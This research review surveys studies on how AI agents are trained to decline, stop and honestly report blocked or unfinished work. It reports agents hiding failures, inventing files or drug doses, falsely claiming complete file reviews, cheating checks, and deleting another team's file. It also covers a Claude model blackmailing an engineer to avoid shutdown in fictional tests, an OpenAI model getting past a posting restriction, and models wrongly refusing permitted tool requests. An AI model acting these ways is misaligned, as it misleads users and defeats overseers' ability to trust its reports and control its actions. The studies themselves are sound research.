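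To make training examples, the researchers restarted a model partway through failed runs like these and gave it hints about what had gone wrong. They kept the 8,577 continuations that an automatic check confirmed had completed the task, then removed the hints. They trained one copy of the model on these recoveries and another on the same amount of text from successful runs of the same tasks.

Training on recoveries helped the model more than training on successes. When the original model took over a run that already contained an error, it explicitly recognized a problem 19.9% of the time. That rose to 23.6% after training on successes and to 35.2% after training on recoveries. The share of tasks that the model completed from a fresh start in at least one of three attempts rose from 9.2% to 13.8% with successes and to 24.5% with recoveries.

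Noticing an error is a first step toward admitting it, so this training might also help honesty. However, Hu and colleagues measured only whether agents noticed errors and how much of each task they completed. An agent that explained the error to the user and stopped would have counted as aware of the error but would have failed the task.

Such endings would often have been useful. Across six agents, runs in which the agent noticed the inherited error succeeded only 15.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% for other runs. In most of the runs where the agent noticed the error, it left the damage in place or repaired only part of it.

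In *ReTerm*, Xie, Feng and colleagues (2026) did similar work with agents that type commands into a computer terminal. A stronger model took over after failed attempts, and the researchers used about 10,000 of its successful repairs as training data. They then used reinforcement learning, starting some attempts from the agent's own recent failures and rewarding only completed tasks. The share of tasks solved on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a standard test, rose from 20.2% to 34.8%. Reinforcement learning without these restarts reached 28.0%.

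Xie and colleagues also discarded repairs that broke an explicit rule in the task, but this removed workarounds only where the task had forbidden them. The agent's instructions included a "done" tool to call when it was confident that the task was complete, but no equivalent for reporting that it could not finish. Yet even after training, the agent recovered from at most 32% of its errors in each of four of the five categories they examined.

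Other projects measure success similarly. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO*, turned a model's failed tool calls into new practice problems. Its error recovery rate rose by 5.7 percentage points, and its overall accuracy rose from 42.75% to 46.75%. In *PALADIN* (2025), which trained agents on tool failures, recovery and task completion were so closely correlated (0.91) that the recovery rate measures little besides completion. Researchers mostly measure stopping in separate studies, such as *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026), which counts how often agents carry on with infeasible tasks.

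A customer-support agent for a referral program is a partial exception. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi et al., 2026) found that about a quarter of the factual claims in human operators' replies lacked full support in the records available to the agent. An agent that copied those replies would learn to state things it could not check. The researchers therefore scored each of the agent's replies on whether its evidence supported the reply and how many of the operator's verifiable points the reply covered.

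Under this rule, a fully supported reply that covered none of those points would earn 0.30 out of 1, before bonuses and penalties. If the system recognized the reply as an honest refusal of an unanswerable request, it earned at least 0.65. A complete and well-supported answer earned 1, so the agent still had an incentive to answer when it could.

Stoianov and colleagues also included examples of stopping in their recovery data. They made examples in which the agent was caught in a loop of repeated tool calls, and tried one version in which it left the loop and another in which it continued. They chose the version in which it left for their supervised model.

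The final agent, trained by reinforcement learning alone, gave written answers more often than the supervised model did (88.9% of requests, compared with 60.2%). A judge flagged 8.6% of its answers for unsupported claims or broken rules, down from 13.6%. The credit for honest refusals was only one of many parts of the scoring, so it is unclear how much it contributed.

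## What models learn from examples of declining and stopping

Models trained on recovery data learn to keep going. Other researchers have added examples in which the right response is to decline, hold still or stop. Most of these experiments concern declining at the start, with only a few on stopping partway.

### Math problems with no answer

Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, studied how reinforcement learning changes a model's willingness to say "I don't know". They trained on 40,007 competition math problems and had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite some of them to be unanswerable. In one original problem, somebody writes the whole numbers from 1 up to some limit on a blackboard and erases one, leaving numbers that average 35 7/17. The erased number must be 7. The rewritten version does not say that the numbers start at 1, so more than one answer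 fits. A model trained in the ordinary way assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37, while the same model trained with some unanswerable problems replied that it did not know.

Two of the researchers checked a sample of the rewritten problems and judged about 87% correct. Some of the others probably still had an answer, and the training rewarded the model for declining those even though it might have solved them.

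Every problem ended with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer. The reward depended on the type of problem:

- On a solvable problem, a correct answer earned 1, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earned 0.
- On an unanswerable problem, "I don't know" earned 1 and anything else earned 0.

Suppose a model thinks that a problem is unanswerable with probability *u*, and that it would solve the problem with probability *p* if there is an answer. Declining then earns *u* on average and answering earns (1 − *u*)*p*, so declining pays when

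*p* < *u*/(1 − *u*).

If a tenth of the problems are unanswerable and the model cannot tell which, it does best to decline whenever its chance of solving a problem is below 11%. That threshold rises to 43% if 30% are unanswerable, and if half are unanswerable, the model should decline everything. A large share of unanswerable problems is therefore risky unless the model can recognize them. If there are none, *u* is zero and declining never helps.

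Song and colleagues trained four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, replacing 0%, 1%, 10%, 30% or 50% of the training problems with unanswerable ones. Training on solvable problems alone, with rewards for correct answers, made all four models abstain less, in some cases by more than 80%. On a set of unanswerable word problems written by people, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 30% of the time before this training and 8% afterwards.

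The table compares models trained on solvable problems alone with models trained on the 10% mix, which contained about 4,000 unanswerable problems.

| Model | Declined the study's own unanswerable problems | Declined unanswerable factual questions | Accuracy on grade-school math | Accuracy on a 2023 math competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 73% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
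| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2% → 90% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 75% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 1% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |

Most of the drops in accuracy were small. On a standard set of 500 math problems, three of the four models lost no accuracy and Llama lost three points. The largest drops were on the competition, but some of that loss may be chance, because the competition has only 40 problems and the 1.5-billion-parameter model lost ten points on it without learning to decline math problems at all.

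The smallest model needed more unanswerable problems. When they made up 30% of its training problems, it declined about 90% of the time, averaged over the three tests of unanswerable questions. Its accuracy on solvable problems stayed near its best, so it could evidently tell the two kinds apart. It probably failed at 10% because it rarely answered "I don't know" to unanswerable problems, so training had little to reinforce.

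Making 1% of the training problems unanswerable, or about 400 problems, barely helped any of the models. With 50% unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on solvable problems was about 45%, compared with 55% with none, and Llama's was 25%, compared with 36%.

The results on factual questions are the most surprising, because the models had practiced only on math. The factual questions came from a set of 1,032 that nobody can answer, such as where all aliens are located. The study's answerable questions were all about math, so a model that declined every factual question would have scored 100% on the factual test. The high rates therefore show that declining carried over from math to factual questions, but not that the models declined only when they should.

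This experiment does not isolate the effect of data. The unanswerable problems taught abstention only because the researchers also rewarded it on them. Without that reward, every reply to those problems would have scored 0. The instruction about saying "I don't know" was not enough by itself, since the models trained only on solvable problems saw it too. The models also had no written examples of abstention to copy. The study is therefore good evidence that a gap in graded tasks can suppress abstention, but weaker evidence about the effect of a shortage in human text or in supervised examples.

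### Requests that no tool fits

Research on tool use tests written examples more directly. In *When2Call*, Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025) made a version of the scarcity argument, noting that public training sets contain many examples of an assistant calling a tool and far fewer of one that has tools but should not use them. Their test contains 1,295 requests that none of the available tools can fulfill. The mismatches are deliberately subtle, such as a request for a student's grades when the tool can only look up student records. For each request, they measured which of four prepared replies the model considered most likely: a tool call, a question asking for missing information, a statement that it could not answer, or an invented answer. Llama 3.1 70B considered the statement that it could not answer most likely for only 50 requests, and Qwen 2.5 72B for 56.

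Llama failed by calling a tool in 1,030 of the 1,295 cases, but Qwen most often asked the user for more information, which would not have helped. So a model may learn to avoid calling a tool without learning to say that it can't do the task.

Ross and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter model in three ways. They trained the baseline on existing tool data. For a second version, they added up to 6,000 new supervised examples, divided equally between calling a tool, asking a question and declining. For the third, they started from the baseline and used preference training on pairs of good and bad replies, including 3,000 pairs in which declining was correct.

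| Training | Correctly declined when no tool fitted | Wrongly declined when a tool fitted | Wrongly declined when it should have asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing tool data | 218 of 1,295 (17%) | 7 of 1,295 (0.5%) | 18 of 1,062 (2%) |
| With supervised examples | 520 of 1,295 (40%) | 9 of 1,295 (0.7%) | 14 of 1,062 (1%) |
| With preference training | 850 of 1,295 (66%) | 138 of 1,295 (11%) | 107 of 1,062 (10%) |

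After training on the supervised examples, the model correctly declined more than twice as often and wrongly declined about as often as before. But it also asked a needless question in 132 of the cases where it should have called a tool, up from 20.

Whether the preference-trained model is an improvement depends on how often requests are impossible. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 requests are impossible because no tool fits them. At the rates in the table, the baseline would correctly decline about 8 of those 50 and wrongly decline 5 of the other 950. The preference-trained model would correctly decline 33 and wrongly decline 101. It would decline more requests wrongly than correctly if fewer than 14% of requests were impossible.

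The multiple-choice format may exaggerate this problem. When the same model wrote its own tool calls on a standard test, it scored 62.5%, close to the baseline's 62.2%. Ross and colleagues warn that their training can make a model favor particular wordings, which would distort a comparison of prepared replies.

Lin, Wen and colleagues (2024) found a similar trade-off in an earlier study, *Hammer*. Training small models on 60,000 tool-calling examples made them better at choosing tools but worse at recognizing when none fitted. They took 7,500 of these examples, removed the correct tool from the list of options, changed the right answer to an empty list, and added the altered copies to the training data. They also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on different mixes of 10,000 examples. As the share of examples with no suitable tool rose, the model got better at declining and worse at calling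 tools. A share of about 10% gave the best overall score.

Lin and colleagues compared their 7-billion-parameter model with xLAM-7B, whose training used the original 60,000 examples. When no tool fitted, their model correctly held back in 73% of cases, compared with 80% for xLAM-7B. When a tool did fit, their model wrongly held back in about 7% of cases, compared with 20% for xLAM-7B. The two models started from different base models and their training differed in other ways, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the 7,500 examples. The data also teaches a model to hold back by returning an empty list, but not to tell the user that it can't help.

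Clear mismatches between tools and requests are much easier for models to recognize than subtle ones. Ross and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter xLAM model correctly avoided calling a tool about 80% of the time on a standard test whose tools often have little to do with the request. The model correctly declined in only 13% of cases on their own test, where the tool and request are closely related and the model also has to choose the right reply.

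### Robots that never learned to hold still

*VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, October 2026) found a more complete failure to generalize in robot policies, which are models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers train these policies on demonstrations that begin with an instruction and end with the task completed, and some developers delete the moments when the robot stands still. As a result, the training data contains no examples in which the robot should do nothing.

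The researchers gave six policies an empty instruction in a simulated kitchen with ten possible tasks, such as turning on the stove or putting a bowl on a plate. All six started moving in every one of 200 trials. Five completed a task nobody had asked for in 30.5% to 94% of trials. Adding the sentence "if no task is given do not move" did not stop any of them from starting to move.

These results match the scarcity argument's prediction for data with no examples of inaction. The mechanism is simpler than in a language model, though, because a policy that has always produced movement has no other response available. Language models are trained on text about people who stop, and the models often stop too.

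Jang and colleagues then tried to add the missing examples. They trained three policies, with different random starting conditions, on 200 demonstrations. In 15% of the training samples, they removed the instruction or replaced it with random letters or a neutral sentence, and changed the correct action to holding still. None of the three policies completed a task in any of 1,800 trials without a real instruction. A policy trained without these changes completed one in 60.5–63% of such trials. The new policies still drifted slightly while they waited, but they almost never touched anything, and they followed ordinary instructions about as well as before.

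But when the instruction named an object that was not in the kitchen, all three policies started moving in every trial and completed some other task in 66–70% of them, compared with 63.5% for the policy without the new training. The training had taught the policies to recognize empty or meaningless instructions, but not to tell whether a task is possible.

The math study had a better outcome, perhaps because its unanswerable problems were harder to recognize. They looked like ordinary problems with a piece missing or changed, so a model had to work through one to find out that it had no answer. The robots could get a perfect score by checking whether the instruction resembled a task. Like the math problems, a request to publish a file looks ordinary, and an agent that lacks permission discovers the obstacle only by trying. Training examples with obviously impossible requests might therefore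 do little for such an agent. But the robot and math experiments differ in many other ways, and nobody has compared the two kinds of example within one system.

### Stopping after the work has begun

A model that learns to decline a task at the outset might not learn to stop one already in progress. In *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with robot policies retrained not to perform one task. They let the original policy begin the prohibited task and then handed control to the retrained one. Some retrained policies never turned on a stove when they controlled the robot from the start, but turned it on every time when they took over halfway. Others left the task unfinished but dropped the bottle the robot was holding.

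Most of the methods in this comparison push a policy away from the prohibited actions without showing it what to do instead. Liu and colleagues took demonstrations of the prohibited task and changed the correct action at every step to holding the arm still and leaving the gripper as it was. They combined these with unaltered demonstrations of other tasks. When each policy took over the prohibited task partway through, the original policy completed it 99.7% of the time and the retrained policy 1.3%, with no dropped objects.

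Both kinds of demonstration were necessary. Policies trained only to hold still could no longer perform any of the permitted tasks, and policies trained without examples of holding still kept completing the prohibited task almost every time. Policies trained on both kinds succeeded at 97% of permitted tasks in one set and 93% in another, close to the original rates.

This supports the idea that developers need to include examples from the middle of a task if they want an agent to stop there. But the researchers chose the prohibited task in advance and retrained the policy for that task alone. Unlike an agent that hits a permission error, the robot did not have to work out that it was blocked or report this to anyone.

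*Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) tested giving language agents an explicit option to quit when a situation was risky or ambiguous, an approach that needs no new training. The option made the agents substantially safer and only slightly less helpful. For future work, the paper proposes training agents to choose between asking for clarification, requesting permission and ending the task.

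Their result suggests that some agents have already learned how to stop and mainly lack a clear way to do it. Developers could easily make a similar change for the terminal agents described earlier, which had no tool for reporting that they could not finish. This change might not reduce false success reports, though, because an agent that wrongly treats its task as finished has no reason to quit.

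The customer-support agent that earned credit for honest refusals is still one of the closest examples of training a language agent to stop honestly. A clearer test would train one agent on examples of trying a task, meeting a real obstacle and reporting what remains undone, and another on the same number of successful runs. Researchers would then compare how often each agent stopped honestly when it met new kinds of obstacles, and how often it abandoned tasks it could have finished.

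### Documents, stories and reasons

Developers can also describe good conduct in documents instead of demonstrating it in example tasks. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried this after Claude 4 models behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The Anthropic researchers considered whether their training had accidentally rewarded such behavior, whether the behavior had spread from other training, or whether the safety training had left a gap. They now think the gap was largely responsible. Nearly all the safety data was ordinary chat without tool-using agents, so in an unfamiliar setting the model relied on what it had learned from human writing, including science fiction about dangerous AI.

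This scarcity argument concerns a different kind of behavior, and the researchers tested it by adding data. They first added about 10,000 examples in which an assistant faced a similar dilemma and did not take the unethical option. Across three tests, this reduced the rate of bad behavior only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much text it fell to about 1%.

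A much smaller dataset, in which a user faces the ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice instead of acting, worked equally well. About 3 million tokens of this text reduced the rate to about 1%, as did 85 million tokens of the direct examples. The model also did better on a broader audit of its behavior than models trained on the direct examples. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. The rate was 19% when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude revised each reply to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

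In a separate experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories of AIs behaving well. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. Many showed an AI calmly handling a difficult conversation and described its thoughts. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

If this approach also worked for agents that get blocked, developers might not need an example for every kind of obstacle. They could write stories in which an AI fails at a task and reports it, or advice for employees who are tempted to hide unfinished work. Kutasov and colleagues did not test whether the approach works for blocked agents. Their reinforcement learning also used tasks meant to reduce harmful behavior, not tasks that reward completion by any means. They caution that their methods would not necessarily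 stop a model from learning to cheat if its training tasks encouraged cheating.

Anthropic's researchers differ in emphasis on how far such training generalizes. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. He also lists attempts to cover up disallowed actions among the unwanted behavior of Claude and other AI systems. Anthropic has used the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, so these observations are some reason for caution.

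On the other hand, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports fixes that carried over to new settings. AI agents designed training methods for ten known problems, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in long simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These problems had established public benchmarks, so the agents could measure whether a fix was working. Deception is the closest of the named problems to a false success report, but an agent may also report success falsely because it never checked whether it had succeeded.

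These findings are compatible. The direct examples in *Teaching Claude Why* had the narrow effect that Lindsey describes, while the examples of advice had a broader effect. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on dilemmas like those in the tests, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from the tests.

### How many examples, and how far the habit spread

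The studies count their examples differently, so the table gives only a rough comparison.

| Study | Examples added | Effect in similar cases | How far it spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | About 4,000 unanswerable problems | Declining rose to 73–90% in three of four models | From math to factual questions |
| Ross and colleagues, supervised | Up to 2,000 examples of declining | Correct declining rose from 17% to 40% | Not tested outside tool use |
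| Lin and colleagues | 7,500 requests with the right tool removed | More declining, less accurate tool use | Not tested outside tool use |
| Jang and colleagues | 15% of training samples | Unrequested tasks fell from about 60% to 0% | To new neutral sentences, but not to absent objects |
| Liu and colleagues | Relabeled demonstrations of one task | Completion after takeover fell from 99.7% to 1.3% | To any tested point in that task |
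| Kutasov and colleagues | 3 million tokens of advice | Bad behavior fell from 22% to about 1% | From giving advice to acting as an agent |

A few thousand examples were usually enough to change behavior substantially, out of the millions in an assistant's supervised data. If the same holds for admitting failure, developers could fix a shortage by adding relatively few examples.

The habit spread furthest when the examples required the model to work out why it should decline, or explained the reasons. The number of examples does not explain how far it spread. The robot policies were trained on a higher proportion of inaction than the math models in the 10% mix, but learned a narrower lesson. This pattern comes from only a few studies, which used different models and tests.

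Training a model to decline more often also has drawbacks. Ross and colleagues counted wrongful refusals directly, while the math study recorded only lost accuracy. Neither measure would show whether a blocked agent had stopped at the first error when a permitted alternative was available. To teach an agent when to stop, developers would need pairs of similar tasks, one with a legitimate way around the obstacle and one without.

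## What agents do when blocked, and how far the data explains it

*Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* already uses similar pairs of tasks to test agents. The impossible tasks were made by removing necessary tools from tasks that agents can complete, so each one has a possible counterpart.

### Stopping when a tool is missing

The researchers began with 2,327 tasks from four existing collections, each with a fixed list of tools. Three strong models attempted the tasks. When all three solved a task, the researchers treated the tools that all three had used as essential and deleted them. This produced 1,036 tasks that should be infeasible. Two people checked 283 of them and confirmed that 94.7% were infeasible. In about half of the others, a remaining tool could do the same job as the missing one.

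The instructions told each model to decide first whether it had the tools for the task, to reply with STOP and a reason if it did not, and not to attempt workarounds. The nine models still wrongly carried on in 23.5% (GPT-5.5) to 73.9% (Qwen3.5-9B) of cases, averaged over the four collections. Skill at the original tasks did not help, since Qwen3.5-9B completed 57.9% of them, compared with 51.1% for GPT-5.5.

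The researchers read 100 of the runs in which a model carried on, and in 91 the model had written a final answer without calling any of the required tools, rather than finding a workaround. They suspect that models had memorized answers from public benchmarks. They describe the answers as correct, but their count of correct answers equals their count of all runs that carried on, so it is unclear how many were correct. When the largest Qwen model reasoned before answering, it tended to suggest outside services the user could try. Some of these replies might have satisfied a user, but the benchmark counted them as failures to stop.

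In a second experiment, a planner model broke the task into steps and identified what each step required, and an executor model carried them out. The table shows how often each model wrongly continued when it worked alone and when it planned for another model.

| Model | Working alone | Planning for another model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23.5% | 12.6–17.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.3% | 15.8–19.6% |
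| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.6% | 7.3% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 57.8% | 2.6–4.1% |

The two models that most often carried on despite a missing tool when working alone did so least often as planners. They could evidently detect that a tool was missing, but often failed to act on it when they also had to finish the task. The study highlights a drop from 54.6% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro working alone to 17.5% when it carried out GPT-5.5's plans. This drop is less impressive than it sounds, because GPT-5.5 working alone carried on only 23.5% of the time.

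The researchers ran these pairs only on the impossible tasks, where a planner that always answered STOP would get a perfect score. The best pair may have stopped too readily. About 5% of the tasks were still possible, but it carried on with only 2.6%.

### Reporting work that was not done

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, tested whether agents that carry on after being blocked tell the user the truth at the end. They wrote 200 tasks in areas such as medicine, law and economics, and arranged for something to go wrong in each. Eleven models attempted the tasks, and GPT-5 judged whether the final reply disclosed the problem. An agent that guessed or made something up still counted as honest if it said so.

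| What went wrong | Average share of runs that hid it | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| The tool for reading the file was broken | 62.5% | 27.5% (GPT-4.1), 97.5% (Kimi K2) |
| The file did not contain the information | 76.4% | 55.0% (Llama 3.1 405B), 90.0% (Kimi K2) |
| The file was unreadable, but a similar one was nearby | 53.6% | 2.5% (Llama 3.1 405B), 90.0% (GLM-4.5) |
| There was no tool for downloading the file | 72.0% | 30.0% (Gemini 2.5 Pro), 97.5% (two models) |
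| The file to download did not exist | 60.7% | 0% (GPT-5), 82.5% (DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus) |

In the similar-file case, the figures count only runs in which the agent secretly used that file instead. When the file to download did not exist, agents wrote a fake one and passed it off as real in 45% of runs on average. The agents usually had the information they needed to report honestly. In one medical task, the agent's own record contained the line "Dose found: None", and the agent then gave the user a specific dose.

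A model's honesty in one situation is a poor predictor of its honesty in another. Llama 3.1 405B almost never substituted the similar file but hid 97.5% of failures caused by the missing download tool. GPT-5 hid no failures when the file did not exist but hid 72.5% of them when the download tool was missing.

Part of the problem came from how the requests were written. Many asked for an answer in a fixed format, such as one option from a list, which left no obvious place to say that a file would not open. When Guo and colleagues removed this requirement for three of the worst models, hidden failures fell from 87.5% to 47.5% for DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, from 95% to 72.5% for Kimi K2 and from 87.5% to 52.5% for GLM-4.5. In a separate test, telling the models not to guess and to report any problem lowered the rates from 64–83% to 25–50%.

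*MCAIR* reused these tasks with three smaller models and tried to use the models' internal activity to detect false reports. A simple classifier estimated the risk of a false report while the agent was still working. When the risk was high, the system asked the agent to check its claims against the record of its actions. This reduced false reports by 40.6% on average, so some of these agents could report honestly when prompted to check.

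#### When nothing is in the way

Agents also make false reports about tasks they could have finished. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* tested twelve models by having them review collections of files, for example to check a billing program for security problems. Every collection was small enough for the model to read in full, and each agent was asked to describe how it had done the review. The eight commercial models ran in their companies' own software. The study counted a file as opened if the agent saw even one line that appeared nowhere else.

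The agent left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. The table shows what it told the user in those runs, for four of the models and for all twelve combined.

| Model | Incomplete runs | Admitted the gap | Did not mention it | Claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 41.0% | 0% | 59.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 82 of 100 | 24.4% | 65.9% | 9.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 of 100 | 17.5% | 8.8% | 73.7% |
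| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78 of 100 | 3.8% | 39.7% | 56.4% |
| All twelve | 774 of 1,140 | 19.6% | 27.5% | 52.8% |

The researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more (76.8%), but they had warned the user.

Gemini 3.1 Pro is another example of why refusals are a poor guide to honesty about unfinished work. It openly refused the three code reviews on safety grounds. In the other two reviews, it did not open all the files in any run, and it misled the user in 34 of 40 runs.

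The researchers also required six of the models to share the work with helper agents. More runs then covered every file, but the reports on incomplete reviews were no more honest, with 83–100% of them misleading, depending on the model.

These tasks were deliberately demanding because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behavior, so the rates should not be read as typical of everyday use.

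#### Reports during a task

Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, asked agents to report their progress as they worked. One part of the study used scripted tasks, such as moving a meeting and then notifying the participants. After moving the meeting, the agent should report that something has changed but the task is unfinished. When the researchers both removed the tool for the next step and said that another system would handle it, false reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4% of responses across nine models.

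This may not be strong evidence that a blocked agent will claim success. Wang and colleagues note that an agent could truthfully use "completed" to mean that it had nothing left to do itself. A follow-up varied the missing tool and the handover separately. Removing the tool made agents send more reports of any kind, including correct reports as well as false claims of completion.

On tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, many errors instead understated the agent's progress. Among the five models that did worst mid-task, 82–90% of incorrect mid-task reports named a stage the agent had already passed, and only 10–18% claimed completion too early. GPT-6 Astra's mid-task reports were all correct once the researchers allowed for its formatting, but only 48.1% of its reports after the task was done were correct. The incorrect ones all described finished work as unfinished.

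So agents exaggerate progress in some kinds of reports but not all. These reports were labels for the software that runs the agent, whereas the false reports in the file reviews were messages to a user. That difference may matter if training rewarded agents for messages that please people, but the studies differ in too many other ways to show that it does.

### Agents that stop readily

Several reports describe agents that stop readily or do too little. If training data contained almost no examples of giving up, one might instead expect agents to keep trying whatever happened.

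According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company's earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they ran into technical restrictions. A newer model, designed to work alone for very long periods, often kept trying. In one case, OpenAI told it to post its results only in an internal chat, but the benchmark's instructions called for a public submission. The new model spent an hour getting past the restriction and submitted its results, while earlier models gave up on that part of the task.

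OpenAI gives no counts, so "often" could cover a wide range. The company also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and that training to correct this helped the model stay within bounds for longer. Some models that look determined may therefore have forgotten their instructions. Still, earlier models usually stopped when blocked, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that models have never learned to stop.

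Users also complain about agents that cut corners. In *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness* (Nolan, 2026), the computer scientist Stuart Russell describes a user who gave Claude Code 80 files to check and fix. The agent reported that all 80 were done, but it had opened only 11. The article also describes a director at the chip company AMD who audited nearly 7,000 Claude Code sessions and concluded that the tool had become lazy, often ending its reasoning early and choosing the easiest action. Anthropic blamed several programming issues, including an attempt to make the model more concise. If that is right, the agent began to do less because of product decisions, with no change in the human writing it had learned from.

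An experiment with Qwen3-Coder-30B, a small coding model, distinguished quitting from cheating. The model had to install a check that blocks faulty code, fix any errors the check found, and then save its work. The experimenters varied the number of errors and ran each version 100 times.

| Errors to repair | Runs that quit without saving | Quitting runs with no repairs attempted | Runs that got around the check |
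|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 58 | 2% | 25 |
| 51 | 64 | 78% | 33 |
| 258 | 76 | 93% | 22 |

With more errors to repair, the model quit sooner and tried less, but there was no detectable increase in cheating. It did not always admit that it had quit. In some runs, it told the user that the blocked save proved the check was working.

Adding a sentence or two about grading to the prompt had a large effect on the version with 258 errors. The model began a real repair in 1 of 100 runs under a prompt that gave credit only for a complete repair, and in 41 of 100 under one that gave credit for each error repaired. The rate of cheating was 12% under both prompts. The model never received a reward in this experiment, so the wording alone changed how often it attempted a real repair. But the experiment tested a single small model that does not reason in writing before it acts, and larger reasoning models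 may behave differently.

Rates of cheating also differ greatly between models. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that covers 20 models on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up storage space. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

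GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8%. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in 8.0%. How often blocked agents cheat therefore varies widely, even among recent models from one company.

### Five explanations and their predictions

Workarounds and false reports have at least five possible explanations. Agents may imitate people, who seldom write about giving up on someone else's task. They may imitate assistant data from which developers have removed failed attempts. Training may have rewarded them for appearing to succeed. They may be pursuing goals and treating restrictions as obstacles. Or they may just be following prompts that tell them to keep going.

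These explanations can all be partly true, but they make different predictions.

| Explanation | Base models | Models with similar human text but different later training | Changes of prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human text | Already carry on and hide failure | Behave alike | Help if they call up writing in which people admit failure |
| Filtered assistant data | Stop about as often as people do in text | Differ according to how many examples of stopping they saw | Help if they make the task resemble those examples |
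| Reward for apparent success | No special tendency to fake success | Differ according to what the graders checked | Help if they change what seems to count as success |
| Goal pursuit | No lasting goal of their own | Become more persistent with training on long tasks | Help more if they change the goal than if they only ask for restraint |
| Prompts that order persistence | Continue in the spirit of the prompt | Behave alike under the same prompt | Remove the behavior when the order is removed |

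None of the studies in this section tested base models, so the first set of predictions remains open. Researchers could test them fairly simply by giving a base model the record of somebody working on another person's task, cut off just after an error message, and sampling many continuations. If the writer in those continuations rarely stopped and reported the problem, human text would be a likely source of the same habit in agents. If the writer often did, but the assistant trained from the same model did not, later training would be the more likely source.

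Comparisons between different companies' models are uncontrolled, so they can't isolate the cause of a difference in behavior. GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5-9B, for example, differ in size, human text, assistant data, rewards and much else. A difference in behavior can still be evidence against an explanation that predicts none.

#### Prompts that order persistence

Agents misbehave even when they are not told to persist, though a prompt can make these problems worse. In the infeasible-task benchmark, models carried on in a quarter to three quarters of cases despite instructions to stop. When Guo and colleagues removed explicit pressure from their requests, most failures still went unreported. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, also found cases of models cheating in evaluations without being told to.

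Researchers may not see every instruction an agent receives. Companies' agent software adds its own instructions to the user's, and these can vary by model. A bug report cited in the overclaiming study describes an instruction in Claude Code, given only to Opus 5, not to use helper agents unless the user asks. The file reviews in that study ran in such software, so unseen instructions could have affected the results. Such instructions are less likely to explain the results of Guo and colleagues, who ran all eleven models in the same open-source software.

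The large effects of format, honesty instructions and grading notes fit every explanation in the table. They show that agents can respond to a blocked task in more than one way, and that small cues influence which one they use. An agent that had never learned to admit failure would not start doing so because a multiple-choice format was removed.

#### Imitation of human text

Agents' rates of cheating range from 0.8% to 62.8%, and OpenAI's long-running model persisted where its predecessors had stopped. Human text is unlikely to be the main cause of these differences, because companies train their base models on overlapping collections of text, and successive models from one company probably share even more of it.

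Comparing models of different sizes within the same family is somewhat cleaner. In the infeasible-task benchmark, the largest Llama 3.1 model wrongly carried on more often than the 70-billion-parameter version, while the largest Qwen3.5 model did so much less often than the smallest (44.7%, compared with 73.9%). If larger models simply learned the habits of human writers more accurately, the error rate should have changed in the same direction in both families. The researchers attribute the difference to how each family was trained.

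Human text could still explain what the models have in common. All twelve models in the overclaiming study misled the user in more than half of their incomplete reviews. A shared source such as the web would produce a shared tendency, which later training could then strengthen or weaken. But companies also use similar training methods, including reward models and graders that score confident answers higher, so the tendency could come from those.

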